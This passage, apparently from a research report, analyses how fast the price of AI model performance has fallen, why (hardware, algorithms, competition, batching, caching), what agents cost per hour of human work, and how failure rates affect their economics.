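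The period studied also affects the measured rate of price decline, but the evidence on how is inconsistent. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that prices may have fallen unusually fast before their data begin, when the technology was new. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's finding that the median rate of decline was higher after January 2024. A more convincing explanation for the difference between their estimates is that Epoch AI's rates come from short series of record-low prices, in which one very cheap model can change the result. Gundlach and colleagues used nearly ten times as many models per benchmark. Zhu's period includes seven months in 2026 when prices were flat, which lowers the average rate of decline.

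The choice of performance threshold can affect the measured price decline more than the choice of method. A study that concentrates on levels of performance that were recently out of reach will find a faster decline than one that includes older levels. Rates can differ even between similar tests. Gundlach and colleagues cite work by Erol and colleagues, who estimated that the cost of obtaining a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23-fold on another.

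Because all these studies rely on benchmarks, better preparation for the tests can look like better value, as may have happened on ARC-AGI-1. To test for this, Zhu checked whether models from different years did unusually well or badly on a benchmark, given their overall capability. Six of the nine benchmarks that Zhu could test showed such differences. Leaked questions would produce this pattern, but so could other changes between model generations.

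When Zhu rebuilt the capability scale without those six benchmarks, the order of the models barely changed (rank correlation 0.998), but the estimated fall in prices dropped from 40% to 29% a year, and its interval now included zero. The distances between models had changed and the price premium for extra capability had shrunk, so the same improvement in models counted for less. Zhu's main estimate allows for errors in the capability scores in a way that tends to understate the premium. Without that allowance, the estimated fall was 59% a year with all the benchmarks and 32% without the six.

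Which rate to use depends on the question. For someone with a fixed task who will switch to the cheapest option, the falls of five to ten times and 13 times a year are the best guides, because they include token use. Epoch AI's median of 50-fold describes how fast token prices fell for older, non-reasoning models up to early 2025, and should not serve as a forecast. Zhu's 40% measures, for economists, how much list prices fell across the market after allowing for better models. A customer who stays with the same model should expect a fall closer to the matched-model figure of 7%.

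### List prices and what buyers pay

These studies use list prices, which may differ greatly from what customers pay. Large firms negotiate private discounts, and developers charge less for jobs that can wait and for text that a model has already processed. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI charges 90% less than the normal input price to reread stored text, but 25% more to store it (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

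Reusing stored text can cut the bill for long tasks by more than half. The most capable version, GPT-5.6 Sol, launched at $5 per million input tokens. A task might use a million input tokens, of which 200,000 are new and 800,000 repeat text already stored. Storing the new text costs $1.25 and rereading the rest costs $0.40, so the customer pays $1.65 for input instead of $5 at the list price.

Nobody outside the companies knows how large private discounts are or whether they have grown or shrunk, so the prices buyers pay may have fallen faster or more slowly than Zhu's index. Even list prices can be ambiguous. Zhu found one model with three prices at launch: the developer's introductory rate, a standard rate, and resellers' prices.

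For 56 models sold through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, Zhu weighted each model by its share of the tokens customers used in 2025. The hedonic index for these models fell sevenfold a year without the weights and about 22-fold with them. Customers apparently favored the models that offered the most capability for the money. But this is a small group of models on one marketplace, whose customers can switch more easily than most. The figures also use list prices.

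The data also exclude consumer subscriptions. Someone who pays a fixed monthly fee gains from cheaper inference only if the developer offers a better model, raises the usage limits or cuts the fee.

List prices fell sharply soon after the flat period in Zhu's index. On 30 July 2026, three weeks after launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI cut the price of Luna, the cheapest version, by 80%. The new rates were $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, down from $1 and $6 (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026). OpenAI also cut the price of Terra, the mid-range version, by 20%. That same month, Claude Haiku 4.5, then Anthropic's cheapest model, cost $1 for input and $5 for output (Willison, 2026). By October, Anthropic was selling the new Haiku 5.5 for $0.10 and $0.50 (thezvi, *AI #189*).

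More capable models became cheaper too. GPT-5.6 Sol launched in July at $5 for input and $30 for output. About three months later, OpenAI offered GPT-6.1 Sol at $2 and $10, according to thezvi's *AI #188*. A matched-model index would record the cut to Luna's price but miss the other two changes, because Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol are new models.

The Luna cut also shows the risk of annualizing a short-term price change. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom*, Luna at its highest effort setting scored 51 on an index of model performance, the same as OpenAI's full GPT-5.4 model from March. GPT-5.4 cost $2.50 and $15, so the token price of that score fell 12.5-fold in about four months. At that rate, it would fall nearly 2,000-fold in a year. The cost of a task may have fallen less than the token price, since Luna could need more tokens to match the larger model.

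OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* makes a more modest claim, that Luna costs roughly 6% as much per task as comparable models from the year before. This is about a 17-fold fall, close to Emberson and Roodman's average, but the figure comes from a company advertising its own product.

### How long until AI costs less than a person

A rate of decline can be turned into a waiting time. Suppose an AI system does a task for *C* dollars, a person does the same task for *W* dollars, and the AI's cost falls by a factor of *f* each year. After *t* years, the AI costs *C*/*f*ᵗ. This equals *W* when

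*t* = ln(*C*/*W*) / ln(*f*)

If the AI costs $1,000 per task and the person costs $50, the AI's price has to fall 20-fold to match the person's. The table shows how many years that would take at different rates of decline. The last column adds $20 per task for human checking, so the AI has to cost no more than $30.

| Yearly fall in AI cost | From $1,000 to $50 | From $10,000 to $50 | From $1,000 to $50, with $20 of checking |
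|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | 1.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 10-fold | 1.3 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 5-fold | 1.9 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| 40% | 5.9 | 10.4 | 6.9 |

The first three rows are the better guide to when AI could first undercut a worker, because an employer only needs one cheap system that can do the job. The last row would apply to a buyer whose costs follow average list prices and whose tasks always take the same number of tokens. Even then, the 5.9-year estimate is very uncertain, since the wait is 3.4 years at one end of Zhu's interval and 27 years at the other.

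If prices are falling fast, an error in the starting cost matters less than an error in the rate of decline. A tenfold error in the starting cost, *C*, changes the wait by 0.9 years if prices fall 13-fold a year, but by 4.5 years if they fall by 40% a year.

Projections can overestimate how long AI will take to become cheaper than people if the starting cost comes from a demonstration in which nobody tried to save money. The expensive run of the o3 preview on ARC-AGI-1 cost an estimated $4,560 per puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person. If the price had fallen 13-fold a year, AI would have taken 2.7 years to become cheaper than a person. It took little more than a year, because much of the original cost came from a very large number of repeated attempts.

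A constant rate of decline is also a simplification. In Emberson and Roodman's data, the cost of a newly reached level of performance falls by 66% in the first quarter, but by only 32% a quarter after two years. If the decline slows steadily between those points, the cost falls 20-fold about ten months after the first demonstration. For a capability that is already two years old, a further 20-fold fall takes nearly two years at 32% a quarter. A task that is still 20 times too expensive long after the first demonstration may therefore take longer to become competitive than the average rate implies.

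However cheap tokens become, the total cost of using AI also can't fall below the cost of checking its work. If checking each result takes $50 worth of someone's time, using the AI can't cost less than paying a worker $50 to do the task.

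## Why prices fall

The price of a given level of AI performance falls when chips deliver more computing for the money, when developers find ways to do the same work with less computing, and when competition cuts sellers' profits. Competition can only push a price down to cost, while better chips and methods lower the cost itself, so their effect can last longer.

### Hardware, algorithms and competition

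Gundlach and colleagues separated the causes of falling prices by looking only at open-weight models, since competition between the firms that host them should keep prices close to cost. They then divided the fall in those prices by the yearly improvement in chips to estimate algorithmic progress, the reduction in compute needed for the same performance.

The table shows the factor by which the cost of a given score fell each year on the GPQA Diamond science questions and on a set of competition mathematics problems. A "best-value" model is one that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

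| Models | Science | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Best-value, open and closed | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Best-value, open-weight only | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Best-value, open-weight only, without hardware gains | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| All open-weight | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| All open-weight, without hardware gains | 0.85 | 1.9 |

The third row is the source of their estimate that algorithms make a given level of performance about three times cheaper each year. The 90% intervals are wide, from 1.5 to 6.8 for science and 1.4 to 7.9 for mathematics, and the estimate covers only the best open-weight models. Across all open-weight models, the science figure is below one, which would mean that a given score became slightly more expensive with the effect of better hardware removed, although the interval includes a moderate fall in price. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were trying to improve other things, such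 as speed or skills these benchmarks do not measure.

They attribute the difference between closed and open models to competition. Comparing the first two rows puts that difference at a factor of about 1.2 a year for science, which is well within the margin of error, and 2.5 for mathematics. Prices of closed models with middling science scores also dropped suddenly at one point, while those of similar open models did not. This looks more like a price war than a technical advance.

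The exact size of the hardware adjustment makes little difference to the result. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year, which means that performance per dollar rises by a factor of 1.43. The Epoch AI analysis they cite estimates that performance per dollar rises by about 30% a year, a factor of 1.3. Heffernan reports in *The 2030 Compute Landscape* that a newer Epoch AI series, which divides the total performance of the chips sold each quarter by what buyers spent on them, shows a gain of about 49% a year since 2023. Using either of Epoch AI's figures gives algorithmic progress of between 3.1 and 3.6 times a year.

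### The markup on open-weight models

The larger uncertainty is whether open-weight prices follow costs. In an earlier analysis, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues noticed that developers of open-weight models often charge much more than independent hosts for the same model. Hosts also charge more for faster responses. Using the lowest price on the market reduces both problems, but even that price may include a charge for speed.

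A rough calculation suggests that markups can be large. *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the full cost of owning and running one of Nvidia's GB200 chips at $2.21 an hour, or about $159 an hour for a rack of 72. Epoch AI estimates that such a rack can produce 400,000 output tokens per second with Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, if each request has eight input tokens for every output token. At that rate, a million output tokens cost about 11 cents. With 128 input tokens for every output token, Epoch AI's figures imply a cost of about $4.40. By comparison, its estimate of what $300 buys from the same model implies a price of about $12 per million output tokens, presumably including input.

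The price is between three and 100 times the hardware cost, depending on how much input the $12 covers. Much of the difference may come from idle hardware, staff and the cost of keeping responses fast, and an independent host may charge less.

If hosts' markup shrank over the 19 months of data, the estimate of algorithmic progress is too high. A constant markup, even a high one, does not distort the estimate because it raises the first and last prices by the same factor. If hosts had halved their markup over that period, that alone would have cut prices by a factor of 1.55 a year, and real algorithmic progress would have been about 2.1 times a year, not 3.2.

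Measurements of energy use avoid the problem because they do not involve prices. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found a 3.1-fold gain in efficiency from better models between 2023 and 2025. Gundlach and colleagues describe this as similar to their own result, but it averages only about 1.8-fold a year over the two years.

### Using fewer parameters

The number of parameters a model uses for each token largely determines what it costs to run. Each parameter adds a multiplication and an addition per token, and the chip also has to fetch it from memory. Developers can therefore lower the cost by getting the same quality from fewer parameters.

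Developers can make a model cheaper to run by training a smaller one on more text. Suppose a model with 25 billion parameters, trained on 16 trillion tokens, performs as well as one with 100 billion parameters trained on two trillion. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so the smaller model takes twice as much compute to train. But it needs a quarter of the arithmetic to produce each token. If enough people use the model, these savings exceed the cost of the extra training.

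Distillation gives the small model better material to learn from. The stronger model can supply worked solutions and the probability it assigns to each possible next token. Those probabilities carry more information than the text alone, because they show which other tokens the stronger model rated as likely. The small model may not be able to do everything the stronger model can, but a customer who needs only some of those abilities may not notice.

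A mixture-of-experts model contains many groups of parameters, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. A model with 400 billion parameters that uses 20 billion per token needs about a twentieth of the arithmetic of a conventional, or dense, model of the same size, but it still needs enough memory to hold all 400 billion.

Among open-weight models, Gundlach and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts designs offered much of the best value at moderate and high cost. No dense model scored much above 60% on GPQA Diamond, but dense models remained cheapest at the lowest scores, possibly because experts stop being useful below a certain size, which leaves little to gain from dividing up a small model. The comparison does not prove that the design caused the savings, since the mixture-of-experts models were often newer and may also have been better trained.

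### Running the same parameters more cheaply

Other methods keep the same number of parameters but reduce the memory and computation each one requires. The simplest is to store parameters with less numerical precision. A trillion parameters take up two terabytes of memory at 16 bits each and half a terabyte at four bits, so the chip moves a quarter as much data. Chips also do low-precision arithmetic faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimates, from limited data, that moving from 32-bit to specialised 16-bit arithmetic gives roughly a tenfold speedup. But too little precision makes a model less accurate.

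Batching, or serving many users at once, saves money because of how models produce text. A model can process the whole input in parallel, but it writes its output one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to read the parameters from memory again. One reading can serve everyone in the batch. In Epoch AI's idealised calculation for Kimi K2.6, with 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens per request, a rack takes

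time = 869 + 0.5 × *B* milliseconds

to serve *B* users, as long as *B* is below about 870. With 100 users, it produces roughly 109,000 output tokens per second. With 870, it produces about 667,000, so the hardware cost per token falls to a sixth. Beyond that point, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and a larger batch only makes everyone wait longer. Long inputs bring the limit down, to about 130 users at 25,000 input tokens each.

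Chips often have spare arithmetic capacity while they wait for memory. In speculative decoding, a small model uses some of it to guess the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in a single pass. Each correct guess saves a full reading of the parameters. Epoch AI estimates that this triples output speed and raises total throughput by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

Reusing stored computation matters most for AI agents, which work through a task in many steps and often use other software. As a model reads its input, it stores intermediate results for each token in the KV cache. If an agent takes 50 turns and each adds 2,000 tokens, a system that reread everything at every turn would process 2.55 million tokens, while one that kept the cache would process only 100,000. SemiAnalysis replayed real coding sessions and found that most of each request came from the cache. This reuse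 is why developers can offer steep discounts on text a model has already read.

The cache takes up a lot of memory, however, and operators have to keep it near the chips that use it. Kimi K2.6 compresses the cache, which reduces memory traffic but requires roughly four times as much arithmetic in one part of the model.

These savings vary by type of use. In their earlier analysis, Gundlach and colleagues found that input token prices were falling almost twice as fast as output token prices. Models that reason at length use mostly output tokens, so their users may have saved less.

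### Why chip speed is a poor measure of capacity

Manufacturers usually describe a chip by its peak speed, the number of arithmetic operations it can do per second. But a chip that spends much of its time waiting for data from memory never reaches that speed. According to Epoch AI, arithmetic performance has historically doubled every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and bandwidth (how fast a chip can move data) have doubled only about every four years.

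Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, therefore introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the index, the index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. Each modelled request has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones. On this measure, one Nvidia GB300 chip is equivalent to eight older H200s, far more than the difference in peak speed would suggest.

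*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) used the index to compare all AI chips sold up to mid-2025 with all those sold up to mid-2026. Their capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1), but their peak 8-bit computing speed grew only 2.6-fold. Most of the difference came from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips provided about 73% of the capacity for agent work and 50% of the peak computing speed.

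The index describes what the hardware could do with good software, and actual performance can be much lower. In a test with the Kimi K3 model, GB300 chips reached about half the predicted output. The 4.6-fold figure is for agents with very long contexts. Answering short chatbot questions depends less on memory, so capacity for them probably grew more slowly.

Tests of whole systems also show larger gains than chip specifications would suggest. The GB300 has 1.5 times the peak speed of the GB200 and costs 1.2 times as much to run, so it should do at most 1.25 times as much work per dollar, but SemiAnalysis measured gains of up to 2.31 times on a large DeepSeek model. The GB300's extra memory allowed a more efficient way of spreading the model across the rack, which did not fit on the GB200. According to a summary on SemiWiki, a chip-industry forum, Blackwell racks produce between 9.7 and 65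 times as many tokens per dollar as the previous generation, depending on how quickly users want answers.

If chips improve inference per dollar by a factor of 2 a year instead of 1.43, some of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues credit to algorithms belongs to hardware, and the algorithmic part of the price fall drops from a factor of 3.2 a year to 2.3. Their earlier analysis largely avoids this problem because it compared what old and new models cost at about the same time, when hosts could run both on current hardware. It gave a rate of 3 to 12 times a year for open-weight models. Better hardware is therefore less likely to explain most of the fall, although a shrinking markup could still affect the result.

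### The cost of training to the same level

The cost of training a model to a given level has also fallen, but this is a separate trend, and developers sometimes spend more on training to get a model that is cheaper to run. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues found that, for models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a given performance fell about threefold a year. They looked only at pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text, so their figure excludes improvements in the later stages, which teach it to follow instructions and reason through problems.

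A later study from Epoch AI, published in December 2025 and also led by Ho, puts the decline at about sixfold a year, with a range from 1 to 50. It places models on a common scale of capability and assumes that

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

where *b* stands for the quality of the algorithms and *k* for how much capability rises with compute. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, developers can reach the same capability with *e*^(Δ*b*/*k*) times less compute. The result is very sensitive to *k*, since halving it would turn a sixfold decline into a 36-fold one. The study estimated *k* from only 12 models in three generations of Meta's Llama family, which helps explain the wide range.

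A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, took a more direct approach. For each of several scores on a general index, he tracked the least training compute any model had used to reach it, and measured how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline across score levels was 16-fold a year, and an average that gave more weight to the levels with better data was almost 60-fold. For example, a Qwen3 model from the Chinese company Alibaba used about a tenth of the training compute of a Qwen2.5 model released seven and a half months earlier, and outperformed it.

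The rates for individual score levels ranged from twofold to nearly 30,000-fold a year, so the average is a poor guide to any one of them. The method also compares models that reason at length with older ones that do not, and it ignores the extra cost of running the reasoning models. Some of the cost apparently saved in training has therefore moved to inference, which may be one reason the apparent saving is larger than the fall in the price of completing tasks.

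The MIRI estimate measures how fast other developers can repeat a result, which is usually faster than the frontier advances. These developers know the result is possible and may know roughly how the leader achieved it. They can also train on the leader's outputs. The leader has no stronger model to learn from and may have to spend heavily on approaches that fail.

The way researchers measure catch-up also makes it look faster than it is. They compare the first model to reach a score, however wasteful its training was, with the most efficient of many later attempts. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach one score, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with much less estimated compute. The gap was that large because Grok 3 had used far more compute than it needed to, not because algorithms had improved that much in a week.

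Progress at the frontier is harder to measure, because it depends on how well old methods would work with today's budgets, and nobody has paid to run that experiment. Researchers can train small models with the old methods and extrapolate, but the result depends on how they extrapolate. A catch-up rate of 16 to 60 times a year may help predict when a smaller developer can train a model as good as today's best, but it does not mean that the leading developer's algorithms improve that fast.

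### What could slow or reverse the fall

If algorithmic progress continues at about 3.2-fold a year, the cost of a given capability would rise only if the hardware cost of a given amount of computing more than tripled in a year. At the 1.8-fold rate from the energy measurements, a doubling would be enough. A shortage could also raise prices without raising costs, since sellers can charge more when customers compete for limited capacity.

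Such a shortage is plausible. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that worldwide capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while token use was growing about tenfold. The comparison is rough because many of those tokens come from small models that need little computing. Juniewicz and You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than during the surge of 2023. The large gain from Nvidia's Blackwell chips will also be hard to repeat. On Epoch AI's index, a GB300 chip scores eight times as high as an H200, but a chip from Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, scores only about 2.2 times as high as a GB300.

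A shortage of memory chips would be especially serious for agents, because a rack with less memory can hold fewer long conversations at once. Each customer then has to pay for a larger share of the rack, even if the processors have spare computing capacity, so figures for peak computing speed would not show the problem.

Electricity may also be a limit. Artificial Analysis now ranks systems by how many agents they can serve per megawatt, because available power increasingly limits AI capacity. Heffernan cites energy-efficiency gains of only about 1.34-fold a year for leading AI supercomputers. An operator that cannot get more power might therefore expand only slowly, even with plenty of chips, unless its models became more efficient.

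Chips designed specifically for inference could ease this limit. OpenAI claims that its own chip, Jalapeño, does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell systems on three open-weight models, according to the business news site Inc. Russia. OpenAI expects to deploy the chip at scale only in 2027, and rivals will also have newer chips by then.

Some of the methods that made models cheaper also have limits. Going from 16-bit to four-bit parameters cuts their size to a quarter, and a developer can do that only once more before reaching a single bit. Batching saves little more once a rack's arithmetic capacity is fully used. Distillation may reduce costs further, but it depends on access to a stronger model, which a leading developer can restrict. For prices to keep falling at the same rate, developers will need new methods as well as wider use of the old ones.

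Prices could also rise if companies stopped selling below cost. Gundlach and colleagues excluded models with a listed price of zero, which they took to be promotions, but they could not identify smaller subsidies. If a developer had been charging half of what a model cost to run, ending the subsidy would double the price. With costs falling five- to tenfold a year, the price would return to its old level in about four to five months. Only repeated increases, or the end of a much larger subsidy, would interrupt the decline for long.

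Even if prices don't rise overall, a customer who depends on one model may have to pay more. Gundlach and colleagues found that the lowest price of some older models rose, generally because cheap hosts had stopped offering them. They left these increases out of their estimates because a newer model can usually do the same work for less. But switching costs money for a firm that has built and tested its software around the old model.

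## What the most capable systems cost to run

Running the best available model became more expensive in 2024 and 2025. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the cost of running each record-setting model on three benchmarks and found that it rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Over roughly the same period, the price of achieving a fixed score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

Both trends can hold because they follow different models. Suppose the best model answers 70% of a set of science questions correctly, at $1 per question. A year later, a smaller model reaches 70% for 15 cents, while the new best model scores 85% at $5. A user who needs only 70% now pays about a seventh as much, but a user who always buys the best pays five times as much. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the price of inference falls tenfold, but a 1% gain in performance takes 100 times as much inference, so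 the new best model costs ten times as much to run as the old one.

The estimate of 3 to 18 depends on very few models. Only seven models in the data set records on GPQA Diamond, and only five on each of the other two benchmarks, so one unusually expensive model could change the rate considerably. Unlike the cost of running record-setting models, the average cost of a run on SWE-bench Verified, the software benchmark, stayed roughly flat, although some models cost thousands of dollars to test.

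### How much progress came from spending more

About half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond was associated with higher inference spending. Among the best-value models, the logit of the score rose by 1.30 a year, but by only 0.68 when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of a run constant. Starting from a score of 50%, the first rate gives 79% after a year and the second gives 66%. The best score available below a given cost also levelled off.

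Spending mattered less on the other benchmarks. Holding cost constant reduced the yearly gain by about 15% on competition mathematics and 19% on software. On the mathematics problems, models that cost ten cents to test took about three months to match models that cost a dollar. Spending may have mattered less because developers had improved models' mathematics and coding skills through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error that does not directly make a model more expensive to run.

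These figures are correlations, and newer models differ in training data and design as well as tending to cost more per question. The "half" finding comes from the best-value models and may not apply to the most capable ones. Among the seven models that set records on GPQA Diamond, controlling for cost made no difference to the rate of progress, though seven models are too few to show much.

A comparison of two Anthropic models suggests a larger role for inference. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, which can reason at length, with the older model he believes Anthropic built it from. He plotted Sonnet 3.7's scores against its output length to estimate what it would have scored if it had written as little as the older model. He attributed the improvement at equal output length to training and the rest to longer outputs.

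| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer output (points) | Share from longer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Competition mathematics | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the longest outputs were about 30 times as long as the older model's, so each use cost about 30 times as much. An earlier Epoch AI analysis attributed roughly half of the gains to training and half to longer reasoning. But the version of Sonnet 3.7 it used to isolate the effect of training still wrote about twice as much as the older model, and Ord's method corrects for that.

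The division is still somewhat artificial, because training taught the model to use long reasoning, and the older model might have gained little from the same number of tokens. Ord's result also covers only one pair of models.

On competition mathematics, Ord attributes 92% of the gain to longer outputs, while Gundlach and colleagues associate only about 15% with higher cost. Both analyses can be right because Ord counts tokens at a single point in time, whereas Gundlach and colleagues count dollars over 19 months. If tokens get cheaper quickly enough, a model can produce much longer outputs without costing more to run.

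### The hourly cost of AI agents

Benchmark questions are short, but the economic case for AI depends more on tasks that take people hours. METR, a research organisation, measures the time horizons of AI agents, mainly on software tasks. It wants to know the best a model can do at any cost, so it keeps spending until more computing stops helping, and sometimes well beyond that point. Its total spending is therefore a poor estimate of the minimum cost of reaching that performance.

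Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* uses a chart that METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5. The chart shows how each model's 50% time horizon grows with the amount spent on a task. Ord calculated an hourly cost by dividing the cost of an attempt by the time a person would need for the same task. If a model succeeds on half of all tasks that take a person two hours, and each attempt costs $20, its hourly cost is $10, however long the model itself takes.

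At small budgets, doubling the spending more than doubles a model's time horizon, the length of task it can handle. Ord calls the point where the hourly cost is lowest the sweet spot. Beyond it, each extra dollar adds less. He also marks a saturation point, where spending 10% more lengthens the time horizon by only 1%. At that rate, doubling the budget would lengthen it by about 7%.

| Worker | Point on the curve | Cost per hour of human work |
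|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of the final plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | 1.5-hour tasks | $350 |
| Human engineer | Lowest rate on the chart | $120 |

GPT-5 costs about $10 per attempt at a 45-minute task and $240 per attempt at a two-hour task, which is about 24 times as much for a task less than three times as long. On the longest tasks in its range, o3 costs nearly three times as much as a human engineer.

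Models with longer time horizons also tended to cost more per hour, both at their sweet spots and at their saturation points. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If they are, METR's trend shows what is technically possible, and practical uses will fall further and further behind it.

The data behind this conclusion are thin. The chart covers only a few models, and Ord did not plot their hourly costs against their release dates. Some models gave an answer only when they had nearly used up their budget, so they may have been making progress where their curves look flat. METR also appears to have estimated the costs of OpenAI's reasoning models from those of an older model, o1. Ord suspects the true costs were several times lower, and a later METR chart based on token counts shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the rest. If o3 cost a third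 as much, its rate for 1.5-hour tasks would be about $117 an hour, almost the same as the engineer's.

### Why failed attempts matter

An agent that charges the same hourly rate as a person is still a bad deal if it fails half the time. Suppose an attempt costs *A*, succeeds with probability *p*, and leaves a person to do the task for *W* if it fails. The average cost is *A* + (1 − *p*)*W*, which is less than *W* only if

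*A* < *pW*

At a 50% success rate, trying the AI first saves money only if the attempt costs less than half of what a person charges. By Ord's figures, a GPT-5 attempt at a 45-minute task costs $10 and an engineer charges $90, so trying GPT-5 first costs $55 on average. For two-hour tasks, trying it first costs $360 on average, compared with $240 for hiring the engineer directly. Checking the results adds to the cost for both task lengths, and an unnoticed failure may be worse than no attempt.

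Retrying helps if failures are due to chance, but not if the model always fails on the same half of the tasks.

*Agent economics*, an informal model posted online, combines the cost of inference with the risk of failure as tasks get longer. In a simple version of this argument, an agent is equally likely to go wrong in every hour of work. If its 50% time horizon is *h*, it completes a task of length *L* with probability 2^(−*L*/*h*). If it has to start again after each failure, the cost per success grows exponentially with length, while a person's cost grows in proportion to it. An agent that costs *c* per hour is cheaper than a person who costs *w* only if

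*L* < *h* × log₂(*w*/*c*)

If the agent has a two-hour time horizon and costs a tenth of the human rate, it is cheaper than a human on tasks of up to 6.6 hours. Cutting its price tenfold again raises that limit to 13.3 hours, while making its time horizon ten times longer at the original price raises it to 66 hours. For long tasks, reliability therefore matters more than price. The calculation exaggerates the problem if someone can catch an error partway through and let the agent continue from there. The original post also has a revised version, published in response to a comment from Ord.

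### Larger tasks or more spending per task

A larger bill can come from longer tasks or from more spending on the same work. To distinguish the two, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suggests comparing performance with cost as a share of what a person would charge for the same task. If a new model can handle longer tasks at the same share, AI has not become less competitive with human labour. If it needs a larger share, developers cannot repeat the improvement many times before the agent costs more than a person.

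Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was sustainable, except for some of the advances behind gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably used much more inference relative to what a human would cost. But he drew his curves from invented data to show what each possibility would look like.

Ord makes the same distinction, so the disagreement is about whether costs have grown faster than time horizons. A reader of Greenblatt's post proposed comparing the doubling times of costs and time horizons. This would be a good test if the costs were measured at the point where each model's curve flattens, rather than taken from METR's total spending.

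The cost comparison also depends on the length of the task. By Ord's figures, GPT-5 costs about a ninth as much as an engineer on 45-minute tasks and the same on two-hour tasks. A firm could save a lot by using it for the shorter tasks, even though it is too expensive to be useful for tasks at the limit of its abilities.

The results of Gundlach and colleagues support Ord in one respect, which is that record-setting models did cost more to run per unit of human work. A benchmark has the same questions every year, so longer tasks cannot explain the higher cost of running it. Spending may have started from a low level, though. Running o3 cost roughly $0.30 per GPQA Diamond question, far less than an hour of a scientist's time, so spending could rise a long way before it exceeded the cost of human labour.

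Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI replied that Ord's analysis leaves out price falls after launch, because it covers only models that were among the best when they came out. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about five million. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost still fell by a factor of about three in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. At the fastest rate Denain considers, tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 when AI first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

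Denain acknowledges that very small models may never have the general abilities that agents need, which would eventually slow the decline. He adds that distilled models seem more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest, so the price of comparable real work may be falling more slowly.

Ord also expects prices to fall after launch, so he and Denain mainly disagree about how long a newly demonstrated capability will take to become affordable. If the cost of a task falls fivefold a year, doubling its starting cost relative to human labour adds about five months to that delay. The delay would therefore grow by about five months a year if each year's best systems started at twice the previous year's cost ratio, but would stay the same if the starting ratio did. Ord's chart does not show whether the starting ratio is rising, because it does not track the ratio over time.

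Outsiders will find it hard to repeat his measurements because OpenAI will stop serving GPT-5 and o3 to developers on 11 December 2026, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026).

Rising costs could also be worthwhile if the work AI systems do becomes more valuable. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, a reader raises OpenAI's argument that the value of its models is growing exponentially along with their costs. This may explain why customers keep paying. But an employer deciding whether to replace a worker with AI would still compare what each costs for the same job.

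### Solving open mathematics problems on a budget

A test on unsolved mathematics problems shows how much failed attempts can add to the cost of running a model. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them for their difficulty and interest, and all were still unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs.

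Epoch AI gave five models one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247. The other four models solved none. The run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution, because the failed attempts used their whole budget.

Epoch AI made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, many with larger budgets. Across all attempts, the model solved five problems, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

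| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
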